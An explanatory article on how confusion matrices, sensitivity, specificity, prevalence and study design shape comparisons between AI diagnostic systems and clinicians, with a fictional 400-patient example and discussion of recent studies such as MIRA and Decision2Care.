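# Comparing the diagnostic errors of an AI system and a clinician: false positives, balance across diseases and concentrated errors

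## How a confusion matrix shows what accuracy hides

An AI diagnostic system is a computer program that takes in facts about a patient, such as symptoms, laboratory results or an X-ray, and names the disease that explains them. To test such a program, researchers often compare it with clinicians. Both diagnose the same patients, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong against a reference diagnosis, which they have agreed to treat as true. The reference may be a biopsy result, an expert panel's verdict or the diagnosis in the hospital's discharge record. The main result is usually the accuracy of each side, meaning the share of patients it diagnosed correctly.

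Accuracy reflects how many errors a diagnostician makes, but not what kind. A diagnostician who sends healthy people for needless scans can have the same accuracy as one who sends people home with a clot in the lung. A confusion matrix separates these errors in a table with one row for each reference diagnosis and one column for each possible answer. Each cell holds the number of patients with that row's diagnosis who received that column's answer.

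### An example with 400 patients

Suppose 400 people come to an emergency department short of breath. By the reference diagnosis, 80 of them have pneumonia, 80 have heart failure and 40 have a pulmonary embolism, which is a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. The other 200 have none of these diseases, and for simplicity they count as healthy. A clinician and an AI system each see all 400 and must give every patient exactly one of four answers. The people and the numbers are fictional. The clinician's matrix looks like this:

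| Reference diagnosis | Called healthy | Called pneumonia | Called heart failure | Called embolism | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | 160 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 200 |
| Pneumonia | 2 | 74 | 3 | 1 | 80 |
| Heart failure | 2 | 6 | 71 | 1 | 80 |
| Embolism | 1 | 3 | 1 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 165 | 113 | 81 | 41 | 400 |

And this is the AI's:

| Reference diagnosis | Called healthy | Called pneumonia | Called heart failure | Called embolism | Total |
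| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | 188 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 200 |
| Pneumonia | 8 | 66 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Heart failure | 8 | 5 | 65 | 2 | 80 |
| Embolism | 11 | 5 | 3 | 21 | 40 |
| Total | 215 | 81 | 76 | 28 | 400 |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The clinician has 160 + 74 + 71 + 35 = 340 correct answers, and the AI has 188 + 66 + 65 + 21 = 340. Both are right in 85% of cases, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

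Each also makes 60 errors, but of a different mix. The clinician raises 40 false alarms, in which a healthy person receives one of the three diagnoses, and 30 of these are for pneumonia. The clinician also misses five cases, calling ill patients healthy, and diagnoses 15 ill patients with the wrong disease. The AI raises 12 false alarms, misses 27 cases and diagnoses 21 ill patients with the wrong disease. A diagnostician's error profile is how the errors, rather than the total, are distributed across the cells.

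Each row shows how patients with the same true condition were diagnosed. Of the 40 people with an embolism, the clinician recognises 35, diagnoses three with pneumonia and one with heart failure, and calls one healthy. The AI recognises 21 and calls 11 healthy. An untreated embolism can kill, so a cautious reader would look at this row first.

Each column of the matrix shows which conditions the people given a particular diagnosis actually had. The AI calls 215 people healthy, and 27 of them, about one in eight, are ill. The clinician calls 165 people healthy, and 5 of them, about one in 33, are ill. The clinician is wrong more often when diagnosing pneumonia, as 39 of the 113 people given that diagnosis do not have the disease.

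A confusion matrix also shows the direction of each error. The clinician mistakes heart failure for pneumonia six times and pneumonia for heart failure three times. These errors go in separate cells because they lead to different wrong treatments. The labels on any published matrix are worth checking first, since some papers swap the rows and columns. *Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians* (Gulen, Gözden and colleagues, 2026) puts the answers in the rows and the reference diagnoses in the columns.

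### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Sensitivity for a disease is the share of patients with the disease who receive that diagnosis, so it is calculated from a single row of the matrix. For embolism, the clinician's sensitivity is 35/40 (87.5%) and the AI's is 21/40 (52.5%).

Specificity for a disease is the share of patients without the disease who do not receive that diagnosis. The clinician wrongly diagnoses an embolism in 6 (4 + 1 + 1) of the 360 patients without one, which gives a specificity of 354/360, or 98.3%. The AI does so in 7, which gives a nearly equal specificity of 353/360, or 98.1%.

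Positive predictive value is the share of patients given a diagnosis who have the disease, and it is calculated from a single column of the matrix. Of the 41 people the clinician diagnoses with embolism, 35 have one (85.4%). For the AI, the figure is 21 of 28 (75%). Machine learning papers usually call this quantity "precision" and sensitivity "recall".

The AI's seven false positives are about 2% of the 360 people without an embolism, which gives a specificity of 98.1%, but they are a quarter of the 28 people it diagnoses with one, which gives a positive predictive value of 75%. The gap between the two measures widens as the disease becomes rarer. *Explore AI Diagnostic Performance*, an interactive tutorial for clinicians by Ravi, Youssef and colleagues, shows this with a simulated pneumonia detector. When the share of patients with pneumonia falls from 30% to 10% and the cut-off for raising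 an alert stays the same, the positive predictive value drops from around 50% to around 25%.

A positive predictive value depends on the mix of patients in which it was measured, and studies often choose that mix for convenience. *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram prediction model* (2026), for example, describes two physicians reading 550 heart tracings, selected so that each diagnosis was about equally common. This is a sensible way to get enough cases in every row of the matrix, but no emergency department has such a mix, so the positive predictive values calculated for each physician would not carry over to one.

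In the invented example, pneumonia shows the opposite pattern to embolism. The clinician is more sensitive (92.5% against 82.5%), while the AI has higher specificity (95.3% against 87.8%) and a higher positive predictive value (81.5% against 65.5%).

### One table per disease

Many studies never print the full matrix. They print a table of four numbers for each disease, in which the only question is whether the patient has that disease or not. To make the one for embolism, add together the rows for healthy, pneumonia and heart failure, then do the same with the columns:

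| Reference diagnosis | Clinician: embolism | Clinician: anything else | AI: embolism | AI: anything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embolism | 35 | 5 | 21 | 19 |
| No embolism | 6 | 354 | 7 | 353 |

The clinician's four counts are 35 true positives, 5 false negatives, 6 false positives and 354 true negatives. According to IEEE's *Confusion matrices*, almost every single-number measure of a yes-or-no classifier can be calculated from them. The reduction to four counts leaves sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value for embolism unchanged.

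The small table hides a difference among the AI's 19 false negatives by grouping them all as "anything else". The AI calls 11 of these people healthy and diagnoses the other eight with another disease. Those eight would presumably stay in the department, where someone might still find the clot, but the 11 might go home.

Specificity also combines groups with different false-positive rates. The clinician wrongly diagnoses pneumonia in 30 of the 200 healthy people (15%) but in only nine of the 120 people with heart failure or an embolism (7.5%). For the AI, the figures are 2.5% and 8.3%. The AI's clear lead in specificity for pneumonia therefore comes entirely from the healthy people. In a ward with no healthy people, the clinician's specificity would be very slightly higher. When there are several diseases, it is safe to treat specificity as a fixed property of a test, as textbooks often do,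 only if the mix of patients without the disease being tested for stays the same.

The three small tables also count some errors twice. If the AI mistakes an embolism for pneumonia, the error appears as a false negative in the embolism table and again as a false positive in the pneumonia table. The errors in the three tables therefore add up to 75 for the clinician and 81 for the AI, though each made 60.

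Accuracy is a worse guide once the table is this small. The AI is right about embolism in 374 of 400 patients (93.5%) but misses nearly half of the embolisms. A program that never diagnosed embolism would score 90%. Balanced accuracy is one response to this problem; it averages the sensitivities of all categories and counts each equally. Which of the two is more accurate also depends on how the diseases are grouped. The clinician has the higher accuracy for embolism and heart failure, and the AI for pneumonia. If the three diseases are merged into one category, "ill", the AI has the higher overall accuracy, with 361 correct answers to the clinician's 355. Merging categories can never lower accuracy, because confusions inside the merged group stop counting as errors, as Miller and Nicely (1955) pointed out in *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, the study from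 which the confusion matrix takes its name. Someone who chooses the categories after seeing the results can therefore partly determine whether the AI or the clinician appears more accurate.

*AI-Enabled regional tele-ECG cloud platform and improving access to cardiovascular diagnosis* (2026) describes a program in southern China that read the heart tracings of 1,166 patients, with cardiologists' diagnoses as the reference. For acute heart attack, there were 62 true positives, 35 false negatives, 14 false positives and 1,055 true negatives. The program's accuracy was 95.8%, but its sensitivity was 64%. For one type of heart attack, which leaves a characteristic mark on the tracing and needs the fastest treatment, its sensitivity was 98%. For a common kind of extra heartbeat, only a third of its alerts were correct.

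One big matrix would hardly have worked in this case, because its categories must exclude each other and a patient can have a heart attack and an irregular rhythm at the same time. Where patients often have several conditions at once, one table per condition may be the only accurate way to present the results, even though it loses some information.

When the diseases exclude each other, the four numbers for a single disease don't show which diagnoses the missed patients received instead, and that can be the most useful information. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (2026) reports that an AI system's errors on abdominal and other emergencies clustered in pairs of similar diseases: an inflamed pancreas and an inflamed gallbladder, and appendicitis and diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the bowel). The hospital diagnoses that define the matrix's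 rows can also be wrong. When physicians reviewed 181 of the cases, they judged the AI's diagnosis clinically valid in 4.4% of them even though it disagreed with the hospital record.

### From speech sounds to diagnoses

The confusion matrix began in the study of hearing. Statisticians had long cross-tabulated counts, and Karl Pearson named the general form, the contingency table, in 1904. Half a century later, Miller and Nicely applied it to mistakes. Five women took turns reading nonsense syllables aloud through a noisy or filtered channel while the other four wrote down what they heard, guessing if necessary. With 16 consonants, the table for each listening condition had 256 cells and recorded 4,000 answers.

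Miller and Nicely complained that earlier research had reported almost nothing but the percentage of words heard correctly, a score that "tells us nothing about the distribution of errors among the off-diagonal cells". They found that noise produced consistent confusions. At one noise level, when a speaker said "p", listeners wrote "k" 65 times, "t" 53 times and "p" only 51 times, and hardly ever wrote "m" or "n". By contrast, cutting out the low frequencies scattered the errors almost at random.

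They also explained why such data were scarce. Each sound must be tested enough times to show how often it is confused with every other, which takes far more trials than measuring a single score. The same problem arises in medicine. A matrix for ten diseases has 100 cells, and in the example above, the 40 people with an embolism are already divided among four.

Speech clinicians adopted the method, and Danhauer and Lucks (1987) wrote of three decades of use. Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, was among the early researchers who used it to compare human and machine answers.

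Medical testing had its own vocabulary, built around a single disease. Feinstein (1975), in *XXXI. On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, credits the terms sensitivity and specificity to Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, a paper concerned especially with X-rays. Some early programs did choose among several diseases. F. T. de Dombal's 1972 system calculated the probabilities of seven causes of abdominal pain, according to the commentary *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*. But yes-or-no questions suited the image-reading networks of the late 2010s, and they shaped the first wave of comparisons between AI and doctors. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Clinicians in Disease Diagnosis*, found nine such comparisons, published between 2017 and 2019. Several asked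 for one of two answers, such as melanoma or harmless mole. Some reported accuracy, while others reported sensitivity and specificity, a false positive rate or a weighted error. Shen and colleagues concluded that AI was on a par with clinicians, but such mixed measures could not support a much more specific conclusion.

Recent comparisons more often report results for each disease, though not always a full confusion matrix. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested MIRA, a system that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and settles on a diagnosis. On 311 emergency cases, MIRA was right in 87.8%, against 78.1% for four board-certified physicians. The paper also reports accuracy by disease. For example, MIRA led by 95.2% to 78.6% on pancreatitis, and the two sides were equal on pancreatic cancer. Accuracy within one disease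 is sensitivity, the diagonal cell divided by its row total. MIRA's lead is real, but every patient in the study had one of eight diseases, so there was no row for healthy people and no false alarms among them to count.

Other recent papers include the matrices. *CardioVascBench* (2026) shows how three AI models confused ten cardiovascular diseases with one another. A general-purpose model's errors were scattered, while a medically trained model repeatedly confused related conditions. The paper suggests using these recurring confusions to direct physicians' checks. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) has matrices for an AI system, senior radiologists and junior radiologists. The AI was more sensitive than the radiologists and had slightly more false positives. This is the reverse of the invented example, so either an AI or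 clinicians can be the ones who over-diagnose more.

The change is far from complete. *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment* (2026), a review of 71 studies, found only eight that compared AI with physicians directly, and for some of these it could list only accuracy.

Gulen and colleagues, who make the same complaint about earlier comparisons, report the results closest to the example of the 400 patients. They gave 50 intensive-care cases to physicians and to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, and asked for the disturbance in the acidity of the blood. The physicians were right in 41 cases and GPT-4o in 36, a difference that chance could easily produce, but their errors differed in kind. Of 24 patients with a mixed disorder, meaning several disturbances at once, the physicians recognised 23 and called none normal. GPT-4o recognised 15,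 mistook five for a single disorder and called four normal. Among the 26 other patients, however, the physicians wrongly diagnosed a mixed disorder seven times and GPT-4o three times. Gulen and colleagues then applied harm weights, which rate how bad one kind of error is relative to another, and GPT-4o did significantly worse. Four patients in one hospital are weak evidence of how often the model would call a mixed disorder normal elsewhere. But a clinician would most want to know about those four errors, and the accuracy figure counts them the same as any others.

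## Setting up a comparison that treats both sides alike

The four mixed disorders that GPT-4o called normal count as errors only because of decisions that researchers made earlier. They decided the correct diagnosis for each patient, which labels could be chosen, which patients to include and what information the AI and the clinician would each get. Any of these choices can move patients from one cell of a confusion matrix to another, and some affect the AI's matrix more than the clinician's.

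The MIRA study is well documented because *Nature* published the anonymous referees' reports and the replies to them in a *Peer Review File*. MIRA appears in much of the file as AIDOC, a name its makers dropped when a referee pointed out that a radiology company already used it.

### The reference diagnosis

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tested Decision2Care, an agent that works through a hospital record by choosing from lists of options and gives a probability for each option. They ran it on 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital. One patient had a CT scan the day after gallbladder removal. The radiologist's report described a collection of blood left by the operation, and Decision2Care gave the diagnosis as haemoperitoneum (blood in the abdominal cavity). The principal diagnosis in the hospital record was cholecystitis, the gallbladder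 inflammation that had led to the operation. The agent's answer therefore counted as wrong, and because the agent was fairly sure of it, it was one of only four confident errors in the study.

Both diagnoses are defensible. Haemoperitoneum describes the patient's condition on the day of the scan, and cholecystitis explains why the patient was in hospital. But the case counts as an error in the cholecystitis row of the matrix, where it looks the same as a failure to recognise an inflamed gallbladder. Three of the four confident errors, including this one, are in that row. Without it, two cases remain to support a suspected weakness in diagnosing gallbladder disease.

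Researchers like discharge codes because nearly every hospital patient has one. But hospitals write them partly for billing, and at the end of the stay, with results that no emergency doctor had. A referee of the MIRA paper raised the problem of timing. Ferber and colleagues replied that they had included only patients whose diagnosis in the emergency department matched the one at discharge. They added that a board-certified physician had reviewed 90 of the cases and agreed with the record every time. The referee had asked for a panel that would reach its own consensus from the early data, which is a stronger check than having one physician confirm recorded diagnoses. Even 90 agreements out of 90 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3%.

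As a side effect, the matching rule also removes patients whose condition the original emergency doctors mistook for something else. Ferber and colleagues left these patients out because some were impossible to diagnose on the first day. But the doctors may have made ordinary mistakes with others, and those are the patients on whom one would want to compare two error profiles.

Other reference standards can also be biased. An expert panel can judge each case on what was known at the time, but its members share training and habits with the clinicians in the test. If the whole profession tends to make a certain error, the panel will side with a clinician who makes it against an AI that avoids it. A biopsy avoids this bias, but doctors take one only when they already suspect disease, so a study limited to biopsied patients will include few cases that nobody suspected. Following patients for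 some months catches more of these cases but also picks up diseases that began after the visit.

If there is money for it, the safest course is to score both sides against two references and check whether the difference between the AI and the clinicians holds under both. A cheaper option is to have physicians review the disputed answers, as they did for the on-premise agent in the previous section. The reviewers must also review the clinicians' supposed errors, because reviewing the AI's errors alone can only raise the AI's score.

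### Sorting answers into categories

Decision2Care made more errors on cholecystitis than on any other disease, partly because cholecystitis was common in the test. The agent worked up 129 cholecystitis admissions five times each, and 144 of its 645 answers were wrong. In 103 of those errors, it chose the code for gallstones without cholecystitis. If gallstone disease were one broad category, those 103 answers would count as correct, and accuracy for the disease would rise from 77.7% to 93.6%. The choice of category also matters for the headline result, because cholecystitis accounts for more than half of the gap in accuracy between Decision2Care and the two best language-model agents that Bao and colleagues tested.

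The finer categories are still reasonable here because an inflamed gallbladder usually calls for prompt treatment and often surgery, while gallstones without inflammation can often wait. A good rule is to give two diseases separate categories when doctors treat them differently, to merge them otherwise, and to decide this before anyone sees the results.

Decision2Care chooses its answers from a list of codes, but clinicians and most language models write free text, so someone has to decide which category an answer like "possible lung infection or tumor progression" belongs in. Ferber and colleagues used a language model for a related task, comparing each answer with the reference and marking it correct or incorrect. A referee objected that MIRA and its judges all ran on GPT-4o, and that a model may favor answers worded like its own. The referee suggested having clinicians re-score a sample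 or using another company's model as the judge.

Ferber and colleagues checked the automated judge against a physician, who rated 200 cases without knowing which answers came from MIRA and agreed with the judge in 96.5% of them. For 37 patients, the physician rated both an answer from MIRA and one from a clinician. The judge showed no sign of favouring either side, although Ferber and colleagues concede that it disagreed with the physician too rarely for the check to have much power to detect a bias.

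At that rate, the judge would misgrade about 11 of the 311 answers on each side. MIRA's overall lead over the board-certified physicians was about 30 cases, so errors of this size could not account for it. They matter more for claims about a single disease, because each disease had only 21 to 45 cases. The disagreements were also not random, since most came from answers that were vaguer or more specific than the reference, like the lung infection above. If clinicians in a hurry write vaguer answers than a language model does, a strict judge will count those answers as diagnostic errors.

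Marking answers correct or incorrect also fills only the diagonal of the matrix. To fill the other cells, someone has to assign every answer, right or wrong, to a disease category. They should do this without seeing the reference diagnosis or knowing whether the answer came from the AI system or the clinician. Someone who knows that the patient had pneumonia is more likely to read "possible lung infection" as pneumonia than someone who knows that the patient had cancer. A simple program can then compare each label with the reference. A language model can assign the categories under the same conditions, provided that people check a sample of its labels for both the AI system's and the clinician's answers.

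### The patients

The 400 fictional patients of the previous section produced a tie, with both sides right in 85% of cases. That tie depended on half of them being healthy. The clinician was right about 80% of the healthy people and 90% of the ill ones, and the AI about 94% and 76%. If those rates stay fixed and only the share of healthy people changes, the results look like this:

| Share of healthy people | Clinician's accuracy | AI's accuracy | Clinician's false alarms per 1,000 people | AI's false alarms per 1,000 people |
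| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90% | 76% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 85% | 85% | 100 | 30 |
| 90% | 81% | 92.2% | 180 | 54 |

The clinician wins easily when the test includes no healthy people, because the AI's main strength doesn't count, but the AI wins easily when 90% are healthy, even though neither has changed. A test set that researchers have enriched with a rare disease, to get enough cases of it, is nearer the top of the table than a real clinic is. The true rates probably wouldn't stay fixed, since a clinician who notices that everyone in the study is ill will stop calling people healthy, but that makes the mix matter even more.

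MIRA's test set belongs in the top row. The referees complained that every case followed one of eight single-diagnosis templates, and that every patient had been ill enough to be admitted to hospital. Ferber and colleagues replied to the first complaint that the patients kept all their other illnesses, that some took more than 30 medicines, and that neither MIRA nor the physicians saw a list of the eight diagnoses. They could say less about the second, because their source, a research database of Boston hospital records called MIMIC-IV, lacks the clinical history of patients who went home from the emergency department.

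Every patient in the earlier test needed admission, so it could not show whether MIRA admits too many people. Ferber and colleagues therefore constructed 80 new cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, including 42 patients who could safely go home. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed it, but also nine of the 42 who did not. Every new patient still has at least one of the two diseases, so these cases cannot be used to measure false-positive diagnoses. Ferber and colleagues also report these results only for MIRA.

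Excluding cases can also bias a confusion matrix. For the MIRA study, two physicians reviewed 600 candidate cases and excluded 26 because essential information was missing, such as the chest X-ray of a patient with pneumonia who had come from another hospital. Of the 26 patients, 15 had cholecystitis. A referee asked how MIRA did on excluded cases, but Ferber and colleagues declined to test this, arguing that neither the AI nor the clinicians could meet the diagnostic criteria without the missing data. That is a fair reason, but emergency departments see such patients too, and what a diagnostician does when the X-ray is missing is part of the error profile.

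Picking cases according to how one side did on them is riskier still. To test predictions of death, Bao and colleagues gave three intensive-care clinicians 72 cases that deliberately over-represented the agent's mistakes. The agent's 90-day predictions were wrong in 46% of these cases, against 26% in the full data. Bao and colleagues also reported results weighted back to the original mix. Without that weighting, the comparison would have understated the agent's performance. Ferber and colleagues also used MIRA's results when they drew the 311 cases for the comparison with physicians, but they kept its ratio of right to wrong answers the same. This keeps MIRA's score in the sample close to its overall score, while the physicians' score can still vary by chance, which seems harmless enough.

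Differences in the mix of diseases are easier to correct for. When Bao and colleagues compared Decision2Care with the physicians from the MIRA study, they re-weighted its results to match the physicians' mix, and its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 84.6%.

### Information, tools and time

The referees' most persistent early complaint was about the choice of physicians. Four of the original six were residents, doctors still training in a specialty, and none was an emergency specialist. Ferber and colleagues replied that residents do most of this work in German emergency departments and that Germany has no specialty in emergency medicine. They then added a second group of four board-certified physicians, whose results the paper now presents first.

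All ten physicians worked with the same simulated patient and the same tests as MIRA. They clicked through a screen modelled on hospital software, while MIRA called the underlying functions directly. MIRA had to finish within 20 turns of conversation, but the physicians had no limit. One referee still thought the task suited an AI better than a human. Ferber and colleagues replied that the tools were identical and that MIRA had the stricter limit.

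Identical tools can still suit one side better. Each side had to order blood tests by picking individual measurements from a list of 246, without the ready-made panels that hospitals use. This takes a program almost no effort but requires a person to click many times. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood measurements in the hospital's records, while the board-certified physicians requested 28.3%.

The difference could easily affect the error profile. MIRA's lead was largest in pancreatitis, which doctors diagnose largely from a blood enzyme called lipase. When Bao and colleagues hid lipase and a related enzyme from Decision2Care, its accuracy in 37 pancreatitis cases fell by 54 percentage points. If some of the physicians who missed pancreatitis never ticked the box for lipase, part of MIRA's lead comes from the ordering screen. A log of the tests each side ordered could show whether this happened,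 which accuracy figures alone can't.

A request for a test that the Boston doctors had never done returned "N/A". A referee found this unrealistic. Ferber and colleagues defended it as safer than having a model invent plausible results, and noted that laboratory machines break down in real hospitals too. The rule favours whoever orders tests most like the original doctors did. It can also give a hint, because doctors who didn't scan a patient's chest probably didn't suspect a clot there.

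Another referee worried that the simulated patient, which drew on text from discharge summaries, told a clearer story than a frightened person in an emergency department would. Ferber and colleagues had a physician check all 933 conversations, and the physician found none in which the simulated patient gave away the diagnosis. They also argued that any remaining tidiness would affect both sides equally. That is doubtful, because a language model may gain more from a tidy written history than a clinician does. The clinician also loses the chance to see the patient, which MIRA never had.

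GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the cases, which would have given MIRA another advantage. The records in MIMIC-IV date from 2008 to 2019, and any researcher who registers can get them. Ferber and colleagues think such overlap is unlikely, but at a referee's request they added a warning that MIRA's score could be an upper bound.

### One answer, several or none

A ranked list from the AI is not comparable with a single answer from the clinician. In the study by Bao and colleagues, when Decision2Care could give only one code, its accuracy was below 70% in four of the 12 diseases. When the right disease only had to be among the first five on its ranked list, accuracy was at least 85.7% in 11 of them. The list ranked just the 12 diseases and "none of these", so a random order would put the right disease in the first five more than a third of the time.

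Allowing one side to abstain affects the comparison even more. Bao and colleagues set a confidence threshold, and Decision2Care kept the 269 of 546 cases that were above it and passed the rest to a clinician. It was right in 265 of the cases it kept, and its four errors there all involved the gallbladder, the bile ducts or the pancreas. The other 67 of its 71 errors were among the cases it passed on. The agent would look almost free of errors if its results on the cases it kept were compared with those of a clinician who had to diagnose all 546 patients.

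One remedy is to let the clinician decline to answer too. Another is to score both sides only on the 269 cases the AI answered, although the AI's answers would still determine which patients are included, and nearly half of those patients had appendicitis, the disease it diagnosed second best. Either way, the matrix needs a separate "no answer" column so that readers can see which patients went unanswered.

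The largest gap in the review file concerned medicines rather than diagnoses, and it came from how the answers were written. In the first version of the paper, MIRA scored 94.6% for prescribing patients' existing home medicines, and the physicians scored 5.1%. MIRA had instructions to list every drug, while some physicians wrote "continue home meds", as busy doctors do, and got no credit. After a referee objected, Ferber and colleagues counted the shorthand as a match. The newly added board-certified physicians then differed from the hospital's record in only 11.5% of decisions. Ferber and colleagues now say the task measures complete documentation and no longer describe it as a measure of clinical performance.

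### What STARD-AI requires

Researchers now have an agreed list of what to disclose about most of these choices. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) builds on the general 2015 checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, with 18 items added or modified after consultation with more than 240 people. Under the guideline, a paper must describe and justify its reference standard. It must define the result categories and separate those fixed in advance from those explored later. It must state whether the patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series, whether they resemble the people the system is meant for, and what other diagnoses the patients without the target disease had. It must also explain how unclear and missing results were handled, and include a confusion matrix, which cross-tabulates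 the system's results against the reference standard.

These are rules about reporting, so a study can satisfy all of them and still be unfair. They require a study to report an analysis of errors only "if undertaken". In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, from a study that used acoustic measurements, the space beside that item is blank. The review *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* lists length and a lack of detailed instructions among the checklist's limitations.

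None of the 40 numbered items specifically covers a clinician being compared with the system. A separate tool from 2021, QUADAS-C, helps reviewers judge the risk of bias in studies that compare two tests. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, this includes comparisons of a model with a clinician. Reviewers check whether both were tested on the same patients, or on patients allocated at random, and whether those interpreting one test were blind to the results of the other.

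The checklist below is for use before counting errors. The right-hand column lists the STARD-AI items under which a paper should report each choice.

| Choice | STARD-AI items |
| --- | --- |
| Pick a reference diagnosis, give the reason, and check a sample against a second reference | 16a, 16b |
| Fix the categories in advance, and split diseases that need different treatment | 15c, 16c |
| Hide the reference and the source of each answer from whoever sorts the answers, and check an automated judge on both sides | No exact match; 12 and 17a are closest |
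| Include healthy people and patients with similar-looking diseases, and count the exclusions for each disease | 7 to 10, 24, 26b, 28 |
| Avoid choosing cases by one side's errors, or weight the results back | 10 |
| Give both sides the same information, and look for places where the format suits one of them | None for a competing clinician |
| Apply one rule on ranked lists and abstentions to both sides | 19 |
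| Print the full matrix for each side | 30, for the AI system |

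## Counting false positives and judging what a reduction is worth

Researchers can count errors once they have fixed the reference diagnosis, the categories and the patients. For false positives, they need to count false alarms in healthy people separately from mix-ups, in which an ill person is diagnosed with the wrong disease. A mix-up is usually worse, because the patient gets a useless treatment and misses the right one. A person with a clot in the lung, for example, may take antibiotics instead of a blood thinner.

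For the 400 fictional patients, the two counts point in opposite directions:

| False positives for | Clinician: false alarms | Clinician: mix-ups | AI: false alarms | AI: mix-ups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 30 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Heart failure | 6 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Embolism | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 15 | 12 | 21 |

The AI has 33 false positives and the clinician has 55, a reduction of 40%. The whole reduction comes from the healthy people, as does the AI's lead in specificity for pneumonia. Among the ill, the AI has more false positives than the clinician for each of the three diseases.

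### How prevalence changes the count

The AI's accuracy overtakes the clinician's once most people are healthy, as in the previous section. The number of false alarms it avoids for each case it misses also depends on prevalence, the share of people who have a disease. Suppose that 1,000 people come, that 950 of them are healthy, and that the 50 ill people have the three diseases in the same proportions as before. If the clinician and the AI keep their error rates, the expected numbers are:

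| Among 1,000 people, 950 of them healthy | Clinician | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms | 190 | 57 |
| Missed cases | about 1 | about 7 |
| Mix-ups between diseases | about 4 | about 5 |
| Ill people with the right diagnosis | 45 | 38 |
| Share of all positive diagnoses that go to healthy people | 80% | 57% |

The AI now avoids about 24 false alarms for each extra case it misses. Among the original 400, it avoided 28 false alarms and missed 22 more cases, or about 1.3 false alarms avoided for each extra missed case. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile therefore depends on where the AI is used.

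Programs that look for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans show the same effect in practice. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) evaluates three commercial programs in Moscow hospitals. In the study's sample, 32% of scans showed a bleed, and 78% of the programs' alerts were correct. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) describes a service in which radiologists read scans remotely and only 2.7% showed a bleed. The program used there had higher specificity than the Moscow programs (92.1% against 87.3%), but only 21% of its alerts were correct. This lower figure is mostly due to the lower prevalence, and slightly to the program's lower sensitivity. With the same error rates as in Moscow, about 17% of the Moscow programs' alerts would be correct in the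 teleradiology service.

### Better discrimination or a stricter threshold

Most diagnostic programs produce a score for each patient, and someone chooses a threshold above which the score counts as a positive diagnosis. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed cases, and lowering it does the reverse. The sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold are the program's operating point.

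A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all the operating points a program could have. The horizontal axis is the false-positive rate (one minus the specificity) and the vertical axis is the sensitivity. If a program separates ill from healthy people well, its curve climbs steeply towards the top left corner. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

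An AI may produce fewer false positives than a clinician because it discriminates better, which gives it a higher ROC curve. It may also do so because it diagnoses less often, which puts it further down and to the left on much the same curve. In that case, a clinician could get the same reduction by diagnosing less often. To find out which explanation holds, researchers can adjust the AI's threshold until its sensitivity equals the clinician's, then compare their false positives.

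With the three diseases merged into "ill", the clinician has a sensitivity of 97.5% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, while the fictional AI has 86.5% and 6%. With a real AI, researchers could use its scores to lower the threshold until it matched the clinician's sensitivity, then count the false alarms again. The fictional AI has no scores, so we assume that those of healthy and ill people would form two bell curves of equal width, the usual textbook simplification. We can then calculate from the AI's two rates that the centres of the curves are 2.66 standard deviations apart. To catch 97.5% of the ill, the threshold must lie 1.96 standard deviations below the centre of their curve, which is 0.70 above the centre of the healthy people's curve. About 24% of healthy people would score above that threshold, so the AI would raise about 49 false alarms among the 200 healthy people, against the clinician's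 40. Its original 12 came from a strict threshold, and its discrimination is, if anything, slightly worse than the clinician's.

*Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* (Ferreira, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in real patients. It compared a commercial AI program with radiologists' routine reports on 959 men in Norway, all of whom later had a biopsy. The AI and the radiologists both graded suspicion on the standard five-point scale, PI-RADS. When grade 3 or higher counted as positive, the AI had fewer false positives than the radiologists (81 to 102) but missed more significant cancers (72 to 33). When only grade 4 or higher counted, the AI had more false positives (74 to 62) but missed fewer significant cancers (99 to 118). The AUCs were 0.739 for the AI and 0.763 for the radiologists, a difference that chance could explain.

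The reversal happens because the radiologists gave grade 3, which means "uncertain", to 125 men, while the AI gave it to 34. Moving the cut-off from 3 to 4 therefore changes the radiologists' results much more than the AI's. Using the same cut-off for both doesn't put them at the same operating point.

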